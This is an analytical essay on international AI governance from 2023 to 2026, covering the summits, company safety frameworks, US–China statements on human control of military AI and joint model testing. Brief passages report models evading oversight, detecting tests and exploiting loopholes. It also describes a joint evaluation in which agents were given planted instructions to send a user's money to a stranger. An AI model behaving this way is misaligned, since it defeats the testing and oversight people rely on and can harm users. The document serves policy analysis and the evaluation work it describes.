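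France and India, which co-chaired the third summit, had interests beyond the danger of frontier models. The aims of the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, include narrowing the digital divide and making progress on the United Nations' development goals. The governments promised to make AI more accessible, prevent a few firms from dominating the market, study AI's effects on work, and limit its energy use. On safety, they praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary promises made there.

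China signed the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. ThePrint lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as endorsers, while Climate Action lists 61 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Late additions might explain the difference. The statement opens by mentioning participants from more than 100 countries, but that figure covers everyone who attended, including companies and academics, rather than only signatories.

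The British government said that it agreed with much of the statement. It objected that the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. It denied that it was following Washington and pointed out that it had backed other initiatives in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The Americans published no comparable explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit came closest to one. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and cautioned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

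The British and American objections were nearly opposite, since Britain wanted a firmer text on security and the United States wanted governments to do less. A skilled diplomat could perhaps have satisfied the British by adding a paragraph, but that paragraph might have made the text even less attractive to the Americans. The British explanation may have been partly an excuse for staying close to a new president, as many critics suspected at the time. But the British government did not use Vance's argument, as an ally that wanted only to please Washington could have done.

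The summit started some practical work. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to track AI's use of electricity, which it planned to launch that April. A working group on governance, chaired by Singh and Verdier, had met for seven months before the summit. The chairs' *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* gives its membership as 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. The group was much larger than the few professionals in a quiet room that Bull pictured, and it had the modest aim of finding points of consensus and mapping what AI governance needed. A group like that can find where its members already agree, but it is poorly suited to trading concessions.

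### Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and its officials wrote a declaration about sharing the benefits of AI. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) begins from the principle of "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, scientific research, training, and secure and trusted systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the principles under these pillars as voluntary.

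India's public broadcaster reported on 21 February that the New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). That figure includes both countries and international organisations, although some headlines reported it as 88 countries. Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later announced further endorsements, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91. According to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the endorsers included the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

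The two governments that had refused to sign in Paris endorsed the declaration a year later. The American delegation had not softened its general position. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it created no governing body and, according to Vikaspedia's summary, stressed respect for national sovereignty.

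Bull thought negotiation hopeless with governments that claim universal authority for themselves. Kratsios's remark does not put the United States among them, because he was refusing to accept such authority from anyone else. That is an ordinary position for a sovereign state and leaves plenty of room for agreements, though it rules out some of the stronger ones, such as a treaty with international inspectors.

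### The wording on risk

All four summits produced texts that welcome the benefits of AI. The first sentence of the Bletchley Declaration is about "enormous global opportunities", and much of the rest concerns everyday matters such as privacy and bias. The texts differ in what else governments were willing to include.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
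| Gravest harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" | No equivalent phrase | No equivalent phrase |
| Loss of human control | "Unintended issues of control" | Models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Weapons and attacks | Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | General language on security |
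| Next step on risk | Shared science, national policies and a research network | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | More work on transparency and the integrity of information | Voluntary sharing of tools and good practice |

The governments at Bletchley also explained their concern, declaring that the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The ministers in Seoul made this general worry specific enough to test by describing behaviors such as a model copying itself without permission. It would be hard to design an experiment that shows whether a model raises an issue of control. In Paris the governments named one risk they said they would keep addressing, the risk to information integrity, which mostly means false or manipulated content. In Delhi they treated security and trust mainly as conditions for getting the benefits of AI.

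The number of endorsers roughly tripled over the same period, which suggests that hosts gave up strong language to collect more signatures. This explanation has some support, since the narrower Seoul group agreed on the most detailed account of the dangers and the broadest group agreed on the vaguest.

Yet the Bletchley text is hard to fit into the pattern. Its endorsers were a varied group that included China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and they all accepted the word "catastrophic". Adding Peru or Norway would not have made the word unacceptable. The Paris text is also hard to fit, because it was weaker but two of the Bletchley endorsers did not endorse it, and one of them complained that it was too weak.

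Two other changes probably had a greater effect. France and India chose different subjects from Britain's, partly because many governments felt that the earlier summits had neglected development. The American government also changed in January 2025. Biden's officials had helped to write the language on severe risk, while Trump's regarded much of the talk about safety as an excuse for regulation. By 2026, a text that both Washington and many developing countries could accept had to be about opportunity. A host that insisted on the Seoul language would probably have lost American support again, and possibly China's.

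### The companies' promises in Seoul

The most demanding document of the four summits was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged and sixteen companies accepted on 21 May 2024. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later.

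Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risk would become intolerable, explain how it would check whether a model was approaching them, and describe how it would respond. If its safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would create a danger or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

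The parties were companies, so the diplomacy was the work the British and South Korean governments did to obtain their promises. The two governments seem to have found an overlap of interests. A company that slows down to test its model may lose ground to one that doesn't, so each has some reason to want a rule that also applies to its competitors. The arrangement also reached further than the governments' own texts in one respect, because Zhipu, a Beijing company, accepted detailed terms on severe risk at a summit whose statements the Chinese government did not endorse.

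The reviews of 2025 and 2026 show that companies complied fairly well with the promise to publish, but much less well with the rest. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had joined had published frameworks, according to METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Some were late, including Elon Musk's company xAI, which released a draft at the time of the Paris summit and said it would finish within three months, but took six.

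SaferAI, a French non-profit, then scored the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria were SaferAI's own and stricter than the wording the companies had accepted, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But SaferAI also found that companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Both are close to the core of what the companies had promised in Seoul.

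Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a fuller account of its safety testing until some weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. The wording of the commitments is consistent with either position, because the companies had promised transparency without setting a deadline for each report.

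The promise to hold back a dangerous model is hard to check, because a company keeps it by doing nothing. Anthropic's conduct offers some evidence of how the promise holds up under competition. The company published the first policy of this kind in 2023, but in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. That is an argument for a negotiated agreement, which the companies had supposedly made in Seoul, but Anthropic evidently did not trust that agreement to restrain the others.

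### Can a promise without legal force be an agreement?

A sceptic might object that the summit agreements do not count as negotiation in Bull's sense, because they are not binding under international law and governments can abandon them at any time.

Bull held that the rules of international society include law, moral rules, custom, and what he called "rules of the game", which states may work out without any formal agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev, for example, ended the Cuban missile crisis with an exchange of letters and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey. They reached an agreement even though they signed no treaty.

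Lawyers have long known that an agreement can matter in practice without being legally binding. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter discussed the problem in *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, which appeared in the same year as Bull's book. He noted that British and American officials did not consider the Yalta and Potsdam agreements binding, though these had dealt with the future of Germany and much of Europe. A vague text can also be legally binding. Schachter quotes the British jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, who thought that an instrument could count as a treaty even if it established only "a bare relationship", without definite articles.

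Governments often choose informal texts because they are easy to abandon. Still, a better test of a promise than its legal form is whether anyone complains when a party breaks it, because people object to broken rules but overlook lapses in courtesy. The companies' commitments do fairly well on this test, since British parliamentarians cited them when criticising Google by name. The governments' texts do badly. No government is known to have publicly accused another of breaking the Bletchley Declaration, perhaps because it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

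### What the agreements changed

Governments attempted and performed Bull's function of negotiation at all four summits, since each ended with a text that dozens of them accepted. The British and American refusals in Paris support this judgement, because the two governments would have had no reason to stay out of that text and join the next one if the texts had meant nothing.

There is little evidence that states behaved differently afterwards. The strongest evidence against Bletchley's influence comes from the United States, whose representatives promised there to develop national policies based on risk. The executive order of October 2023, issued before the summit, was such a policy. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, although the Bletchley Declaration remained in place and the United States was still an endorser. The ministers who had promised proposals on thresholds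 missed their deadline, and no country seems to have faced consequences for it.

South Korea's safety institute is better evidence, because the government pledged to create it at its own summit and did so within months. But hosts have an unusual incentive to have something to announce, and South Korea might well have founded an institute anyway, given its technology industry.

The companies' commitments probably had the largest effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the summit did not prompt them. Amazon, Microsoft and several others published their first frameworks afterwards, a number of them in the last days before the Paris deadline. Some cited the Seoul commitments as the reason, a visible link between a summit and later action that is missing from most of the record.

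California passed a law in September 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice of July 2025 contains a similar requirement for companies that sign it. Lawmakers could as easily have taken the idea from early company policies as from the Seoul summit, but by then the promise diplomats arranged at Seoul had made safety frameworks common across the industry.

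## The leaders' statements on human control of nuclear and military decisions

The AI summit declarations contain very little about war. The United States and China discussed it separately when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and reached a one-sentence agreement about nuclear weapons. The meeting lasted ninety minutes, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and also covered North Korean troops in Russia and American limits on technology exports.

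### The wording of the Lima statement

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed, in vaguer terms, to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

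The Chinese foreign ministry published two accounts the next day. In its formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed" rather than "affirmed" the need for human control, and the sentence on military AI is missing. A few hours later, a spokesperson released a fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and includes a call to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain".

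These differences are slight. Affirming a need is a little closer to a commitment than stressing it, but the spokesperson also used "affirm" and listed the point among the understandings the presidents had reached. Everything after the verb is identical in all three English texts, so officials had almost certainly agreed on those words in advance. Beijing may have cared less about the sentence on military AI, since it left that sentence out of its formal readout.

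The sentence on nuclear weapons was also new. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two governments' readouts and found that the American one largely repeated the previous year's and that its one notable addition was human control of nuclear weapons.

### What the sentence leaves open

The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, whether a state is striking first or striking back. It rules out letting a machine launch nuclear missiles by itself. The word "maintain" implies that both countries already have human control over this decision, so neither had to change anything to comply.

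A decision to use nuclear weapons comes at the end of a long process that relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, describe NC3 as a set of connected systems that monitor the situation, help with planning and decisions, manage the forces and carry out orders. The presidents reached no agreement on most of these functions. A government could still let AI search satellite data for signs of an attack, estimate the attack's size and recommend targets for a response, as long as a person gave the order.

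The statement sets no minimum time for that person to think. It also doesn't specify who the person must be, so a president or a junior officer in a missile bunker would qualify. It provides no way of checking compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't inspect the software in a command post, and engineers can change that software without visible signs.

### A warning system that complies

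Suppose a country uses AI to detect missile attacks. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to travel between the United States and China. Satellites detect heat two minutes after the apparent launch. By the fourth minute, the AI has combined this with other data, classified the event as an attack by forty missiles on the country's silos, and drawn up three options for a response. Officers need until the tenth minute to reach the leader and brief him. If he wants to launch his missiles before they can be destroyed, he has to decide by about the twentieth minute, because the order must still reach the crews, so he has about ten minutes. He might have almost none if the missiles came from a submarine near the coast.

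The leader gives the order himself, so the system satisfies the Lima statement, but he may have no sound way to judge the information it gives him. The AI might, for example, recognise 999 out of every 1,000 real attacks and give a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in twenty-seven years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a million such days would bring about a hundred false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm on an ordinary day would have only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a hundred, the same alarm would have about a 99 per cent chance of being real.

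The right response therefore depends mostly on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. A leader has to make that political judgement in minutes, while looking at a screen that shows 99.9 per cent accuracy. That figure would itself be partly guesswork because, as Mennesson and Harjani point out, engineers have little data on which to train or test such systems. They add that staff under pressure may rely too heavily on a machine's advice because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

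In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced a simpler version of this problem when his satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons. His job was to assess warnings, and the Lima statement leaves that part of the process open to automation.

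### From the 2022 commitment to Lima

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022. In a joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they committed to maintaining human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Petrov's work would count as "informing" such a decision. The three governments described the commitment as their long-standing policy.

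Nover writes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that Beijing had resisted making a public declaration of this kind. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three Western powers. China generally disliked discussing its nuclear forces, which were much smaller than America's. In July it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to endorse a text on military AI at a conference in Seoul.

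China nevertheless accepted the sentence in Lima two months later. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how Beijing had come to change its position. He replied that he couldn't speak for the Chinese, and added only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had when the presidents met a year earlier. The narrower wording may have helped, because "the decision to use" doesn't cover how China gathers or processes its warnings, whereas "informing" would have invited questions about both.

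Asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he was not suggesting that anyone had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He described the sentence as a basic principle they could build on.

### Is it worth promising what both sides would do anyway?

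Long before he wrote about diplomacy, Bull defined arms control in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) as restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments policy, including the number and type of their weapons, where they deploy them and how they use them. The Lima statement restrains use, so it is a small piece of arms control in Bull's sense. Sullivan used a narrower definition. He told reporters that arms control was about how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, and he preferred to call the statement "nuclear risk reduction", an effort to avoid mistakes and miscalculation.

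Bull judged an arms control agreement by whether it made countries more secure, and thought some agreements could make them less so. By that standard the Lima statement looks weak. American policy on the matter was at least two years old, and Washington had restated it in a memorandum on AI the month before the meeting. Sullivan's remarks also suggest that neither military was planning anything different.

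But governments may not stay so cautious. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Its designers considered a fully automatic version before choosing one in which officers in a bunker would make the final decision. China may have more reason than the United States to worry about a surprise attack because its arsenal is smaller. After Lima, a Chinese general who proposed an automatic system would be asking his leaders to break a promise Xi made to an American president.

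The promise is hard to verify, though each side has some reason to believe the other. An automatic system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would have little reason to deny having it. This argument is not conclusive, because the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret.

The main danger of the Lima statement is that Washington and Beijing could cite it as proof that they had dealt with nuclear AI while both rushed to automate their warning systems. The statement probably still did more good than harm, because it ruled out the most extreme option without disadvantaging either side. But most of its value depended on the further agreements Sullivan hoped for, and he admitted in Lima that he had no assurance Donald Trump's administration would pursue them.

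### Votes at the United Nations

Other governments tried to build on the Lima statement. Mexico led work on a resolution about AI in nuclear command, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly quoted the statement and urged other countries to make similar declarations. It went much further than Biden and Xi had, demanding human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and urging nuclear states to publish doctrines explaining how they would ensure this. It also expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows" and the human tendency to trust automated advice.

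The resolution, which is not legally binding, passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The United States thus voted against a text that approvingly quoted its own promise. Mennesson and Harjani report that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications, and that China gave similar reasons for abstaining. AI might, for instance, catch a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves.

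These governments objected to letting everyone else set the terms of human control, but none argued that a machine should decide to launch nuclear weapons. Bull would have found this objection familiar. In *Arms Control and World Order* (1976), he questioned whose interests the American and Soviet arms agreements served, since they also helped to preserve the two powers' position above other states. But states without nuclear weapons have a strong claim to be heard, because a nuclear war that began with a faulty warning would spread beyond the countries that have them.

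American policy on military AI more broadly had also changed. In 2024 a committee of the Assembly approved a general resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favour. In November 2025 a similar text passed by 166 votes to 5, but this time the United States voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The 2025 text mainly encouraged states to keep working on the problem and arranged a three-day meeting for 2026.

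### The conferences on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed the subject at a separate series of conferences started by the Netherlands and South Korea. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China endorsed a general call for the responsible use of AI in war. About sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse it. The blueprint kept humans responsible for the use of military AI and called for appropriate human involvement.

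At the third conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, did not endorse the principles, though both had earlier supported the vaguest text. This still left room for an arrangement between the two, since a government can reject a text written by dozens of countries and accept one it has negotiated with its main rival.

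### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi may have reached such an arrangement in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is Trump's term for AI. According to AsiaOne, Bessent counted this among the trip's major achievements.

His account leaves the scope unclear. He began with "any military decisions", but in the same sentence said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later spoke of any "major military operation". A rule about every military decision would forbid navies to let a warship's guns detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Many warships carry guns that can do this, because a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot. A rule about major operations would not affect these guns, and might also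 permit a drone to choose and kill a single target without human approval.

Bessent also spoke of human involvement, whereas the Lima statement requires human control. An officer who has four seconds to approve each target on a list is involved in the decision, but he controls it only if he has enough time and information to refuse.

China's account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone, and its summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI. Xi had said much the same at the White House two months earlier, as a headline in The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) shows. His words in Shenzhen are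 therefore poor evidence of a new agreement.

Even if China accepts Bessent's version, the two governments may not mean the same thing by "autonomous". Breaking Defense explains that Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it has started. Hardly any military would want such a weapon. Under that definition, China could promise not to use autonomous systems for major operations and still automate nearly every part of those operations.

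Neither government has published a text that contains the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it would work. They had recorded the results of Xi's September visit to Washington more carefully. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists those results in numbered points. One point only recalls that the two countries were allies in the Second World War, and an agreement to keep humans in charge of armies would have deserved at least as much space.

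| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or only "major" ones |
| Requirement | Human control | Human involvement |
| Who announced it | Both governments | Bessent, in a television interview |
| China's account | The same words on nuclear weapons | A general call by Xi to keep AI under human control |
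| Written record | Matching readouts | None |

The Shenzhen understanding would be more important than the Lima statement if both sides stood by it, because armies use AI far more often to choose targets and guide drones than anyone is likely to use it in a nuclear command post. A nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action, so the understanding would also renew the Lima promise under Trump, who was not a party to that promise.

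As an agreement, though, Lima is much stronger. A Chinese official who denied that Xi had accepted human control of nuclear weapons would have to contradict his own foreign ministry. An official who denied that Xi had accepted Bessent's rule could say that the treasury secretary had misunderstood a conversation, and there would be no text to prove him wrong. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but an agreement that only one side has described commits the other side to little.

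Neither agreement is known to have changed a military order, a weapons programme or a budget, though some changes may be secret. American diplomacy in the days after Shenzhen shows little sign of a new approach. On 21 November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to continue their talks on autonomous weapons but left open whether any future rules would bind them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome partly to American and Russian opposition. Washington could, without contradiction, reject a global treaty and still want an understanding with Beijing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put Bessent's rule in writing.

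## Gathering information about other states' AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing can look inside the other's command posts or laboratories to see whether people are really in control, so each must learn what it can in other ways. Journalists and spies can gather some of this information, but according to E-International Relations, Bull thought diplomats were uniquely placed to learn how a country's leaders think.

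Governments choose what they let foreign diplomats see. A country with a powerful new weapon usually wants its enemies to know the weapon exists, but not how to defeat it. Bull's example was the military attaché, an officer at an embassy who openly studies the host country's armed forces. The host invites him to parades and exercises, keeps him away from much else, and posts an attaché of its own to his capital. He knows the host has chosen what he sees, and he can infer something from those choices about what the host wants him to think.

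An official who asks a foreign counterpart about AI is in a similar position. How much he can learn depends on whether he asks what the other country's systems can do, what its government intends, or how it guards against accidents.

### Abilities, intentions and safeguards

Diplomats are least useful for finding out what a rival's AI can do. Anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download, and many of the best Chinese models are free to download. An American engineer could learn more about one of them by testing it for an afternoon than an ambassador could by talking to officials for a year. It is harder to find out what a laboratory has built but not released.

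Diplomats are much better placed to learn what a government intends. No test of a model can show whether a government would use it to attack another country's power grid. A few people would make that decision, and diplomats may know some of them personally.

Safeguards are the most promising subject for talks between rivals, because one country's accident can harm the other. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. This revealed little, because knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone open it. AI safeguards are harder to discuss openly, because a full account of how a company stops its model from helping hackers would also show hackers what they have to get around.

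Information can also serve either everyone or only the state that has it. A scientific finding about AI is no less useful after a rival government reads it, and may become more useful because the two governments can then argue from the same facts. Intelligence in Bull's sense serves the government that gathers it. If Washington discovered a weakness in a Chinese system, the discovery would lose most of its value once Beijing learned of the weakness and fixed it.

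### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a scientific account of AI that they could all use, and their summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Governments choose most of the panel that advises Bengio. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice lists the members as of July 2025. The thirty countries invited to Bletchley could each nominate one person, as could the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some nominated professors and others officials, while Japan nominated an executive at Sony. China's member was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the American member was Abby Warren,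 a lawyer at the Commerce Department.

By the second edition, the United States was the only one of the thirty missing from the panel. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report. American companies still reviewed drafts, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. No Chinese AI company is listed as a reviewer, though two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

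Panel members could comment on the science but not dictate the text, and the writers made no policy recommendations. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, programming and working without supervision. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably do some programming jobs that take a person half an hour. A year earlier, they could reliably do only those that take under ten minutes. Later models soon went far beyond half an hour.

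Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had also become less trustworthy because models more often detected that they were being tested or found loopholes, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A government that sincerely wanted to tell a rival what its country's newest model could do might therefore be wrong. Bengio and his colleagues thought methods of managing the risks were improving but still inadequate.

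They also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late.

The report summarises existing research, most of it public, so it is not intelligence in Bull's sense. Any government with good scientists could have assembled much of the same material. But no government alone could have produced an account that both Chinese and Western nominees had examined. A Chinese official can use the finding about unreliable tests without taking an American official's word for it. However, the writers relied on AI companies for some important evidence, such as signs that groups linked to governments were using AI in cyberattacks. On such subjects, the shared account depends on what the companies chose to disclose.

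The United Nations has since created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its forty members on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it (Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026)).

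The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the members covered more subjects, including the economy, human rights and child safety. They too concluded that clear evidence might arrive too late for governments to act on it. The two groups' agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and both groups draw on much of the same research.

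Nobody has yet traced a particular law or budget to either report. The American withdrawal also shows that a shared understanding has limited effect. The United States still has access to the findings, which some of its own scientists helped write, but its government no longer supports the process.

### The network of safety institutes

In November 2024, the safety institutes created a network for testing AI. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, but Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025.

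At their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably contributed too. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and governments can agree to measure AI well even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

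The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation and helping to "counter authoritarian influence" among the reasons for American membership. Beijing would reasonably take that phrase to refer to China. The Chinese government seems unlikely to join a network that one of its leading members uses partly for this purpose, even if the other members wanted it to.

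China and the United States, whose companies build the most powerful models, do not currently sit together on the advisory panel of Bengio's report or in the network. China is only on the panel, and the United States is in the network but no longer on the panel.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in early 2025, which examined whether models followed safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists six other participants in that test, and the United States is not among them. The same nine members carried out the third.

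*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the third test, which was of AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on hacking. In Singapore's part, each agent faced 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and others were innocent requests that contained a trap. For example, an agent might have to post tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password, or read a document with a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money was at risk.

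Two models served as the agents and two others as judges. People then marked each attempt pass or fail, and the researchers compared these marks with the judges'.

| Model | Role | Result in the third joint test |
|---|---|---|
| A, larger | Agent | Passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average |
| B, smaller | Agent | Passed about 23 per cent of tasks on average |
| C, larger | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language |
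| D, smaller | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language |

These pass rates were far below those in the second test, in which models only had to answer questions. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use its tools, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the agent did harm. The researchers ran each test only once, and some agents seemed to notice that the situation was not real. One agent invented personal details for a false identity while warning the user to use such simulations responsibly.

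The findings about the judges are more useful to other institutes, which will be tempted to let one model mark another's work because testing by hand is slow. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually too lenient and made the most mistakes in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on such a judge to test a model used in Kenya could miss problems that a Kenyan would notice.

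A foreign intelligence service would learn very little from these results. The researchers wanted to improve methods of testing agents, not to rank countries or companies. They did not name the models, so a reader cannot tell whether any came from China.

The network also divides the work unevenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the members' roles across the three tests and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the third test, including the tools they required, but there is no record that it ever ran a model. There is no record that Canada did either, and Canada is much richer, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles. Still, a member that has never run the tests would find it hard to check a result or to repeat the test when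 a new model comes out.

At their San Diego meeting, the members agreed that testers should explain what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the members could not settle how much information to share, because a detailed account of how to draw out a dangerous ability might help someone else reproduce it. NIST claimed that many of the agreed points reflected work CAISI was already doing. If so, the United States influenced the other members' methods more than they influenced its own.

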